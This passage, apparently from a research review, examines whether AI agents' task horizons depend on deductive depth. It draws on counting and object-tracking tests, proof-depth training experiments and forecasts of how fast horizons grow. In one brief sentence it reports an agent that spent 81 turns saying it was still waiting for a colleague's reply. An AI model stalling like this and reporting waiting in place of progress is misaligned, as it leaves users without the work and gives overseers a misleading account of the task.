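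The flat stretch may also have lowered κ for the older models, because a success rate that barely changes over part of the range makes the whole fitted curve shallower. The flat stretch explains little about the strongest models, for which Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI model an ability score without converting it into human time at the end. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the study's own corrected horizons did. This close match suggests that METR's method may have been measuring ability on the task suite and expressing it in minutes. If so, a correlation between horizon and reliable depth would show that better models reason more deeply, but it would be little evidence of whether long tasks consist of long deductions. The suite's longest tasks take about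 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay straight beyond that.

### Falling on agent tasks, rising on chains

The evidence from synthetic chains suggests the opposite, since GPT-4o's errors on permutation puzzles became more frequent with depth. Its 50% depth was about 22 swaps and its 80% depth about 9, which gives a κ of about 1.3. Hilton's list also includes GPT-4o. On METR's first suite, it had a slope of 0.82 and a 50% horizon of about 9 minutes, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 minute 40 seconds and a κ of about 0.67.

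GPT-4o therefore has no single conversion rate between steps and minutes. Its 50% values give about 2.4 swaps per minute of human work, and its 80% values give more than twice as many. A factor chosen to match one success rate will be wrong at the other. (The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o.)

The contrast between the puzzles and METR's tasks is too weak to show that agents avoid the build-up of errors by seeing the results of their actions and fixing their mistakes. Every swap in a puzzle is the same kind of step, whereas METR's tasks range from trivial to hopeless at any given length, and that variation alone is enough to bring κ below 1. The rise on the puzzles is also uncertain, because deeper puzzles use longer rows of numbers.

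The horizontal axes also differ, with the puzzles measured in steps and METR's tasks in minutes. If a task ten times as long contained only about three and a half times as many error-prone steps, a κ of 1.3 measured in steps would become about 0.67 measured in minutes. The risk per step could then rise on METR's tasks just as it does on the puzzles, even if the agent repaired nothing. Telling these possibilities apart requires data on when each error occurs in repeated runs of the same task, which pass-or-fail results don't include.

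## Comparing the two measures across the same models

If long deductions are the limiting factor for AI agents, the models that reason most deeply should also have the longest task horizons. But few models have scores on both kinds of test, and the two could easily correlate for other reasons.

### Two scores that would rise together anyway

Almost every measurement of language models has gone up since 2023. Advertised context windows, for example, have grown about 80-fold. Newer models have longer windows and longer task horizons, so the two correlate, even if a longer window does nothing for an agent on most of METR's tasks. General capability also produces misleading correlations, because a better model usually scores higher on most tests.

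A partial correlation removes some of this effect. It measures whether models that do better on one test than their general capability predicts also do better on the other. For two scores x and y and a control z, it is

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If x and y are related only through z, the top line is close to zero.

The usual control is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks using item-response theory. Each model gets a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is σ(a · (C − D)), where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no outside scale like human time. This lets Epoch AI combine very different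 benchmarks, but the resulting scores, such as about 128 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 155 for Claude Opus 4.6, have no meaning on their own.

Two measures of AI progress can also speed up within months of each other. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A match between two measures' growth rates would therefore prove little more than a match between their rankings does.

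### Counting identical letters

The largest comparison to apply this control is Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They asked 205 models to count the letters in a row such as "a, a, a, a". The models had no tools and had to reply with a single whole number. The row started at one letter and grew by one each time, and only an exact answer counted as correct.

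Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the row length that best divides its record into two parts, so that the model is right more than half the time below that length and less than half the time above it. This resembles a reliable depth at the 50% threshold, but for counting instead of deduction. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again on a longer row. (Many models were measured twice, with reasoning on and off.)

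The median capacity is 50 letters and the highest, for Claude Opus 4, is 627. Capacity depends on how the row is written. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Even so, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the row. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20–30%, so small gaps between models mean little.

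Accuracy falls abruptly near the limit. When the researchers rescanned ten models, it typically fell from 80% to 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. If the risk of error were constant per letter, the same fall would take a stretch about 20 times as long, or twice the capacity. Models therefore do not lose count through a small, constant risk at each letter. These results depart from the p^n formula much more than those on the permutation puzzles do.

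Counting is not deduction, because no letter's contribution depends on any other, so a person could count the letters in groups and add up the totals. Dai and Fan chose counting as the simplest case of tracking something that changes at every step and that no single part of the text records. They suspect that long-running agents need this ability, but do not claim that counting well is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

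### A link that general capability does not explain

Twenty-seven of the models have a METR horizon, and 24 of those also have an index score. Across the 24, the rank correlation between counting capacity and horizon is 0.83, and it falls to 0.74 after controlling for the index score. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

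The reduction is small because the index is only moderately related to counting. In Dai and Fan's scores for the 24 models, the index has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with counting capacity and 0.90 with the horizon. If the index were the only link between counting and the horizon, the two should correlate at about 0.66 × 0.90, or 0.59.

Dai and Fan screened 66 benchmarks, so one strong correlation could have been luck. If there were no real link, the chance of a partial correlation as strong as METR's would be about 0.00005. It is still below 0.004 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability by the number of tests. Balrog, a set of games, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, had equally strong raw correlations with counting, but their partial correlations were only 0.07 and 0.30.

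The result is less secure than it seems from the probability. The 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.87, and 17 of the 24 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Without Anthropic's six models, the partial correlation is 0.65. Counting capacity may also add little to predictions. For developers left out of the fit, the index alone explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when Dai and Fan resampled the models, the 95% interval for this change ran from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30.

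Model size could also explain the link. Across 103 models with published sizes, parameter count has a rank correlation of 0.69 with counting capacity. Larger models might count further and complete longer tasks for separate reasons. Dai and Fan could not control for size because developers have not published it for most models with a METR horizon.

It is also unclear why counting would matter to an agent that can write down its progress. Dai and Fan suggest that a model still has to take in all its notes at once at each step, so its capacity without writing may limit the length of the notes it can use. They propose testing this by varying the length of the notes.

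### Similar rankings, different growth

A measure can rank models in the same order as the task horizon and still grow far more slowly. Suppose three models can count to 30, 50 and 60, and have horizons of 5 minutes, 1 hour and 10 hours. The rank correlation is 1, although the horizon grows 120-fold and the highest count only doubles.

The real data show a similar difference. The median counting capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, a 1.6-fold rise. At that rate it would double about every four and a half years, while METR's horizons have doubled more than twice a year since 2023. The estimate is rough because the 2023 group has only four models and the 2024 median was lower than the 2023 median, at 27.

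Medians also include many small models, while METR's trend follows the best ones. The best counting capacity rose steeply at first, reaching 627 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but no later model in the study beat it. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 100 minutes to 719, while counting capacity stayed near 600. Counting capacity then fell to about 158 for Opus 4.7 and 133 for Opus 4.8. The correlation excludes these two models because the data has no METR horizon for them. Including them would probably weaken it, since their horizons are unlikely to have fallen by three quarters too.

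The number of letters a model can count is also not proportional to its horizon. GPT-3.5 can count 60 letters for each minute of its horizon, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can count about 0.2. Better counting therefore cannot account for most of the growth in horizons, although it might help explain why some models have longer horizons than others of similar general capability.

### Keeping track of objects

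Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan think reasoning did not help because a note such as "40 so far" is useful only if the model can find the place it refers to, and every place in the row looks the same.

The second test is closer to deduction. Four objects start in four places, a list of swaps moves them around, and the model has to say where one of them ended up. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before, and a reasoning model can write down the new arrangement after each swap. Reasoning improved the results of 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6. GPT-5.2 could follow about 4 swaps without reasoning and at least 700 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 46 either way. The 95% interval for the median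 factor is wide, from 2.5 to 59, partly because several reasoning models ran out of output tokens before reaching the maximum number of swaps they could follow.

Object tracking appears to predict the horizons of METR's agents less well than counting does. Since those agents can reason too, we would expect the opposite if long chains of dependent steps determined their horizons.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rank correlation with METR's 50% horizon |
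|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.90 (24 models) | – |
| Counting capacity | 0.66 (24 models) | 0.83 (24 models) |
| Object tracking, reasoning off | 0.18 (18 models) | 0.44 (14 models) |
| Object tracking, reasoning on | – | 0.39 (17 models) |

With so few models, neither tracking result in the last column differs significantly from zero. The sample is also skewed towards recent releases, whose horizons differ less, and many of the scores with reasoning on are only lower bounds. The results are therefore weak evidence against a link between dependent steps and task horizons, but they do not support one.

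Squaring the correlations in the middle column gives the share of the variation in rank that each measure has in common with the index. This share is about 81% for task horizons, 43% for counting, and 3% for object tracking without reasoning. General capability therefore accounts for most of the differences in horizon between models, but for much less of the differences on these synthetic tests. Nobody has made the same comparison for proof depth, so it is unknown how much of the variation in reliable depth the index would explain.

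### Mathematics problems on a scale of human time

Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems, each with a single number as its answer. People usually solve them with some mathematical insight and a program. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 of these problems to estimate horizons by METR's method. The problems are stated in full at the start, so they are closer to deduction tests than most of METR's tasks are. The data contain 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of models and settings. Holmes and Schmitt took the human time for each problem to be the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, measured from when the site published the problem.

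The "base" models could run code up to 200 times per attempt, so this was not a test of unaided reasoning. But they submitted only one answer and got no feedback on it. The agents ran the same models inside a program that could break a problem into parts, try again, or submit several answers and get feedback on whether each was right.

| Model | 50% horizon, base | 50% horizon, agent | 80% horizon, base | 80% horizon, agent |
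|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 min | 86 min | 14 min | 49 min |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 min | 104 min | 11 min | 41 min |

With the same underlying models, the agents' 50% horizons were 2.6 and 5.4 times as long. A horizon can evidently grow a great deal without any change to the model. Holmes and Schmitt caution that this was not a controlled experiment. The agents attempted fewer problems, and the number of attempts varied. The 90% interval for the Grok agent's 50% horizon runs from 49 minutes to more than 100 hours.

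Among base models, the best 50% horizon rose from about 5 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later. A fitted trend gives a doubling time of about 75 days, a little shorter than METR's 89 days for models released since 2024. The horizons depend heavily on which people's times are used. GPT-5.4's horizon would be 2.7 hours using only the fastest person on each problem, and 107 hours using the fastest 50.

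The success curves are steeper than METR's. For a typical base model, the 50% horizon is about twice the 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times under a constant hazard rate and four times or more for METR's agents. METR's curves may be shallower because its tasks are much more varied than Project Euler problems. But the choice of human times also affects the steepness. With times from the 50 fastest people, GPT-5.4's ratio rises from about 3 to about 6.

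Holmes and Schmitt also tested a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that the effort AI systems need grows faster than human effort as problems get harder. They divided all the tokens a model wrote on a problem, including those from failed attempts, by its number of correct answers, and fitted the relation

tokens per correct answer = a · (human time)^b.

The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations that could be fitted, whereas Gowers's suggestion implies that it is above 1. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so the model uses about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. If the number of error-prone steps increases in the same way, horizons would grow faster than reliable depth.

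However, tokens are only a rough substitute for steps. Models may waste tokens checking answers to easy problems, which would lower b. The fits also exclude problems that a model failed more than half the time. All five configurations with b above 1 were agents, though most of those estimates are very uncertain.

### Five models with published step counts

None of these tests directly measures the number of deductive steps. The closest substitute that covers a wide range of step counts is the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, although each sum requires far fewer dependent rounds than it has additions. The comparison below is this reference's own calculation from published values. The step counts are for 80% accuracy. Grok 4's horizon comes from *tdko's Shortform*, and the other four horizons come from the METR values listed by Dai and Fan.

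| Model | Steps in one turn | METR's 50% horizon | Steps per minute of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 137 min | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 75 min | 5.8 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 110 min | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 39 min | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | 27 min | over 3.7 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, except that Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Sinha and colleagues do not give an exact step count for DeepSeek-R1, and if it is above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120, the correlation would be 0.8. The number of steps per minute of task horizon varies fivefold across the models, although the simple theory of compounding errors predicts that it should be constant.

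Some of this spread may come from the horizon estimates. GPT-5's rate would fall to about 10 steps per minute with the longer horizon that METR later estimated on its revised tasks. But METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so using the new value could mix results from two sets of tasks. The step counts and horizons also use different success rates. Matching them would change every model's steps per minute, and would also change the spread if the models' success curves have different shapes.

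Five models are too few to establish whether the two measures are related. They can be ranked in 120 ways, five of which give a correlation of at least 0.9, so chance alone would produce one that high about 4% of the time. The release dates are an even bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1 first appeared in January 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August, which is exactly the order of their horizons. Step counts therefore cannot predict the horizon ranking any better than release dates do.

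In a different set of five models, however, the rank correlation between reliable depth and task horizon is only about 0.15. These are the dated model versions that were both tested on Guo and colleagues' permutation puzzles and given horizons by METR: GPT-4o from November 2024, o3, DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-R1 reached a depth of 29 swaps and Claude Opus 4.5 only 27, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 is about nine times as long.

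## Training experiments: reinforcement learning as a common cause

Released models differ in size, data, age and developer, so comparing them can't show what lengthened their task horizons. Training experiments hold most of these factors fixed. Researchers take one model, change what it is trained on, and test it before and after. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, and training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If such training is the common cause of both trends, it should increase both the depth at which models reason reliably on closed-form problems and the length of the tasks that agents complete.

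### The price of a deeper proof

Wang and colleagues used ScaleLogic to measure how much training a deeper proof requires. They mainly used the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. For each target depth D, they trained a fresh copy on four-option problems of every depth up to D and counted the updates, T, it needed to answer 90% of unseen problems correctly. Each update used 256 problems, with eight attempts at each.

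ScaleLogic builds each proof backwards from its conclusion, which is harder in richer logics. A rule with "and" has two premises, so a proof could double in size with every layer, but a cap on the number of rules prevents that. Rules with "or" are harder to handle because a statement like "Orla is a fep or a mool" establishes neither alternative. The generator therefore adds either a fact that excludes the unwanted alternative or a rule that leads from it to the same conclusion. Rules with "for all" apply to anyone, so the model has to match them to the people in the problem. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from every configuration with an automatic theorem prover and found no errors in the answer key.

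In all five logics, training followed a power law,

T = a · D^γ,

where a is a constant and γ depends on the logic. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of updates by 2^γ. The last column is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It shows how much training would have to grow each year for depth to double every 3.6 months, the latest reported doubling time for task horizons.

| Logic | Deepest training problems | γ | Cost of doubling depth | Growth in updates per year (illustration) |
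|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 96 | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 11-fold |
| plus "and" | 28 | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 47-fold |
| plus "not" | 28 | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 60-fold |
| plus "or" | 20 | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 130-fold |
| plus "for all" | 14 | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 400-fold |

With bare if-then rules, each extra layer took about the same number of additional training updates. Reaching depth 16 took 12 updates, and reaching depth 96 took 80. But in the richest logic, reaching depth 8 took 98 updates and reaching depth 14 took 414.

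The illustration probably understates the growth required, because each update takes more computation as problems and answers get longer. Measured in arithmetic operations, the exponents run from 1.44 to 3.12, and the yearly growth would have to be between 28-fold and about 1,350-fold. Better training would reduce the growth required. When Wang and colleagues started with shallow problems and added deeper ones as the model improved, the exponent for the richest logic fell from 2.60 to 2.30, which halves the 400-fold figure. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, had slightly lower exponents throughout.

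The bigger problem with the illustration is that it holds the starting model fixed, while AI companies begin each generation from a stronger model, which may need far fewer updates to reach a given depth. The power law also comes from a narrow range of depths, from 4 to 14 in the richest logic, with one training run at each depth. Nobody knows whether the curve continues to depth 140.

Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can raise reliable depth in a model whose architecture doesn't change. The training required grew more slowly than exponentially over the depths tested. Copies trained on deeper proofs also did better on proofs deeper than any in their training, but the copies trained to depths 12 and 14 were guessing by the time proofs reached about three times their training depth.

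### Depth is not what transfers best

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained copies on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The copy trained to depth 14 in the richest logic improved its average score from 49.4% to 60.1%. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 22% to 44%.

The copy trained on if-then chains 96 steps long gained only 2.3 points. If other reasoning tasks mainly required long chains, this copy should have gained the most. It also trained for far fewer updates, which could explain part of the difference, but when Wang and colleagues compared copies after about 100 updates each, the copy trained on the richest logic still gained more (6.3 points against 2.3). Handling several premises, alternatives and general rules seems to matter more than the length of the chain.

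As a control, Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate correct written proofs, without reinforcement learning. It solved 97% of new logic problems, compared with 90% for the reinforcement-learned copy at the same depth, yet its average on the eight benchmarks fell by half, to 24%. A model can therefore get better at deduction while getting worse at other tasks, although the decline here probably comes from narrow imitation overwriting older skills. Reinforcement learning improved benchmark scores only when it rewarded correct answers, not when it rewarded answers at random or for their format alone. Rewarding correct answers also more than tripled the length of the model's reasoning, from 1,700 tokens to 5,600.

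Similar gains appear with other puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that, after pretraining, was trained on constraint puzzles and no mathematics problems, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On a set of olympiad problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

### Chaining easy problems together

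ScaleLogic varies depth within a proof, whereas *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links whole problems together. It uses primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and makes each answer part of the next question. For example, a babysitter's wages might set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy it might set the number of pages in a letter. The model receives all the problems at once and gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

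The main model was Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. It trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 updates at each stage. A comparison copy trained only on single problems, using the same amount of computation.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Expected if errors were independent | After single problems only | After chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
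| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 56.7% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The copy trained on single problems became more accurate on them than the copy trained on chains, but it gained almost nothing on chains. Under the p^n formula, better step accuracy is enough to let a model complete longer chains, so this result counts against the formula, at least for a weak model. Training on chains raised reliable depth, measured in whole problems at a 50% success rate, from one to two.

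Motwani and colleagues explain this by splitting the success of each step in two. One part, p, is the chance of solving the problem on its own. The other, σ, is the chance of handling whatever the chain adds, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The probability of being right after j problems is then

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1).

By this formula, σ at the second problem rose from 0.51 to 0.79 with training, while p rose by only three points. Motwani and colleagues suggest that σ decays as chains lengthen, but in the untrained model it fluctuates (0.51, 0.69, 0.40, 0.64), so the evidence for a steady decline is weak. Part of σ may reflect harder arithmetic rather than memory, because feeding one answer into another question produces unusual numbers.

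The order of training mattered because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains, so a group of eight attempts would all fail about 75% of the time. After training on chains of up to four problems, it solved 9.2%, which lowers the chance that all eight fail to about 46%. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training directly on full-length chains requires batch sizes that grow exponentially with chain length, while lengthening the chains in stages requires only linear growth. Copies trained with the same amount of computation on five-problem chains alone, or on a random mixture of lengths, solved 1.5% and 0% of five-problem chains, respectively.

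Training on chains of problems improved performance on unfamiliar problems unevenly. The score on a propositional logic test rose from 23% to 47%, whereas ordinary training on single problems reduced it to 12%. The AIME 2024 score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3 of the 30 problems. Scores rose by three points on questions about very long documents and fell slightly on geometry.

### Long chains in cluttered surroundings

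Agents rarely get the steps of a reasoning problem in order, and they often have to pick them out from irrelevant material, as when fixing a bug in a repository full of unrelated files. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on reasoning depth and on the complexity of the surrounding material. Their problems are generated stories in which objects change hands. Depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. Complexity, from 1 to 6, controls how many other storylines there are and how much they overlap.

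Zhu and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 107 million parameters, from scratch so that they knew all of its training data. They first trained it on problems with depths of up to 4 and the two lowest levels of complexity. They then applied reinforcement learning using one of 15 recipes. Each recipe had 220,000 problems, spread over different parts of the 60 combinations of depth and complexity. An answer counted as correct only if the written steps were also correct.

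Training recipes that covered both depth and complexity did better overall than those that extended only one. Deduction benefited more from practice on depth than on complexity. Outside the combinations it had practised on, the model kept roughly 50–70% of its gains in deduction. But on problems that require reasoning backwards from a known outcome to the missing event that caused it, performance outside the practised combinations fell below its starting level. Debugging often requires this backward reasoning, so training on forward deduction may be a poor guide to what an agent needs.

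Zhu and colleagues also found that mixing easy and hard problems from the start beat moving from easy to hard in stages, the opposite of what the other two studies found. Differences in design explain much of this disagreement. ScaleLogic keeps shallow problems in the mixture as it adds deeper ones, and in *h1* every long chain contains shorter ones. Zhu and colleagues dropped each block of problems when they moved to the next, so the model could forget it, and they scored the model on the whole grid instead of mainly on the harder problems. Their staged recipes did help in the harder regions of the grid.

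### Agents that need more actions

For agents, the nearest equivalent to these experiments is *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning but require different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. When a task requires more actions, a model finds a complete solution by chance less often, and when it does, the single reward at the end gives little indication of which actions led to success.

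*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies, bundling several actions into one and dividing the goal into subgoals, that worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks longer than those they had practised on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. According to the research index labindex, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which is very small.

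*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows the scarcity of reward more directly. Its experiments made small random changes to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and scored each variant on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. As the minimum rose, the scores fell and differed less between variants, so training had little to indicate which changes were improvements. Longer agent tasks thus pose the same problem as the five-problem chains, which almost always failed.

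Skills learned on short tasks do not always transfer to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step workflows by imitation until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and no sixteen-step ones. When all earlier actions had been correct, so that its own mistakes couldn't mislead it, its accuracy on single actions past the fourth step was 69% in the eight-step workflows and 50% in the sixteen-step ones.

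Simple compounding of those figures fits the results well. Four further steps at 69% give a success rate of about 22%, close to the 25% observed, and twelve further steps at 50% give practically zero. Errors on these workflows seem to compound much as the theory predicts, but with a step accuracy that drops once the workflows are longer than those in training. Longer workflows also leave more and larger files, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the drop. The contrast with Kim and colleagues could come from imitation, where the model sees only perfect runs, or from the bundled actions, which shorten the task.

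Larger systems benefit from training on long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent trained first on pieces of long runs and then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. It outperformed strong baselines on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. But training on longer runs can also make an agent less reliable. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent trained on longer runs often produced a working script, noticed a minor flaw, and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one simple task it succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent trained on shorter runs. Eight attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference, but across the whole test, the agent trained on longer runs also took more turns when it succeeded.

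### The untested step from puzzles to long tasks

Reinforcement learning on proofs raises models' reliable depth, and reinforcement learning on agent tasks improves agents, so it is a plausible common cause. These results don't show that the same training raises both measures, let alone that depth gained on puzzles lengthens a task horizon.

Nobody has yet shown that transfer. Wang and colleagues used only closed-form benchmarks after ScaleLogic training, as did the main experiments in *h1*. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer in design, because it trains models on generated puzzles and tests them on new kinds of puzzle and on separate tool-use tasks. But the training also teaches models to write tools for the puzzles, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of deeper deduction. The opposite experiment, training an agent on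 long tasks and then measuring how deep a proof it can follow, is also missing.

Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on tasks like their running sums as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient, because a real agent chooses among many possible actions, and its plan affects both how many actions it needs and how accurate each one is.

A direct and fairly cheap test would be to train two copies of a model with equal computation, one on shallow proofs and one on deep proofs in the same logic, and give both agent tasks that take people from one minute to several hours. If deductive depth limits agents, the copy trained on deep proofs should have the longer horizon, and its advantage should grow with task length. A third copy, trained on ordinary mathematics, would show whether deep proofs do anything that other reinforcement learning doesn't. The models in these experiments are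 so small that every copy would probably fail most of METR's longer tasks, so the test would need a stronger model or much shorter tasks.

### Why horizons began to grow faster

Without such a test, the case for a common cause rests largely on timing. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that o1 did far better on hard mathematics and science questions than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without using much more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that METR's horizons began growing faster a month after the preview, but that general capability began improving faster five months before it. Dates estimated from a handful of models may easily be off by several months.

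Researchers also disagreed about whether the faster growth would last. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt thought the data fitted a one-time jump with the release of o3 in April 2025, followed by growth closer to the old rate. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

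Growth has been faster than that. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, ten months later, the 50% horizon rose from two hours to about twelve, a doubling time of just under four months. At one doubling every 170 days, GPT-5's horizon of three and a half hours would have reached about a day by November 2026, but the best agents had reached about a working week by then. Greenblatt had already changed his view by the time of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months and describes successive models as better than expected. A single jump at o3 no longer seems to explain the growth well.

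According to a different argument, published soon after METR's January 2026 update, the burst could last longer but would still end. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computation that goes into a model. A company can then increase it fifty-fold while raising the total by only about half. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half the total, another fifty-fold increase would multiply the total by about 25. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total computing budget. On this argument, the doubling time would therefore return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

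ScaleLogic allows a rough estimate, though it is far from a frontier model. With its exponents for arithmetic operations, the first fifty-fold increase in computation would make proofs 3.5 to 15 times deeper. If computation then grew fourfold a year, depth would double every 9 to 19 months. Longer tasks might slow training further. A commenter on Greenblatt's August 2025 post pointed out that a model learning eight-month tasks might need more than two months to finish a single attempt.

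The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when METR's new results gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This counts against the argument but doesn't refute it, because companies don't publish how they divide their computation and the predicted period runs to the end of 2027. The choice of tasks, which METR made without rigid criteria in its January revision, may also explain a little of any apparent change in speed.

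### Pretraining, context and software

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, could also raise both measures. Greenblatt took GPT-5 as weak evidence that pretraining was not the main source of recent gains, since OpenAI had probably built GPT-5 on a pretrained model not much better than the previous one. The companies seemed to be getting more for their money from reinforcement learning.

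Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Redwood Research estimates that task horizons without written reasoning double about once a year. Even the fast end of its range, 167 days, is slower than METR's 131-day doubling time for task horizons since 2023. If unwritten reasoning is a fair gauge of pretraining progress, pretraining improves too slowly to explain the growth of task horizons on its own.

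A model's answers without written reasoning may not be a fair gauge of how much pretraining contributes. The two measurements use different questions, and a better pretrained model could gain much more from reinforcement learning than those answers suggest. Every experiment here on proofs and chained problems started from a pretrained model, and none varied pretraining alone.

Longer context windows are a weaker candidate for the common cause. In ScaleLogic, depth rose while the limit on the model's written answer during training stayed at 8,192 tokens, and the chains in *h1* fit easily into any current model's context. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and a system's ability to keep information between sessions. An agent working on a week-long task does need somewhere to keep its notes, but this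 can be either a larger context window or external storage managed by the surrounding software.

Agent software is a more plausible explanation, since the same models had time horizons several times as long with it on Project Euler problems. This is less of a concern for METR's own estimates, which barely changed when it adopted new testing software. But developers may also train models to make better use of the tools available to them.

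Bundling actions, as Kim and colleagues do, could produce such a gain without changing an agent's deductive ability. If a new tool lets an agent do an hour's work in half as many actions, each as reliable as before, its task horizon doubles, but its score on a proof-depth test without tools stays the same.

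## Experiments on how much of an agent's task must be done in sequence

The number of actions an agent takes on a task depends partly on the agent's habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, the agent trained on longer runs averaged 23.1 turns on a task with the text editor Vim, compared with 13.0 for the agent trained on shorter runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, because repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In one run it describes, the agent spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a colleague's reply.

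Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured how many turns a task requires by telling agents how many they could use and looking for the smallest limit under which they still succeeded. The agents worked in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output. Most of the supposedly long tasks that the agents could solve needed no more than three turns.

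### Turns that an agent cannot merge

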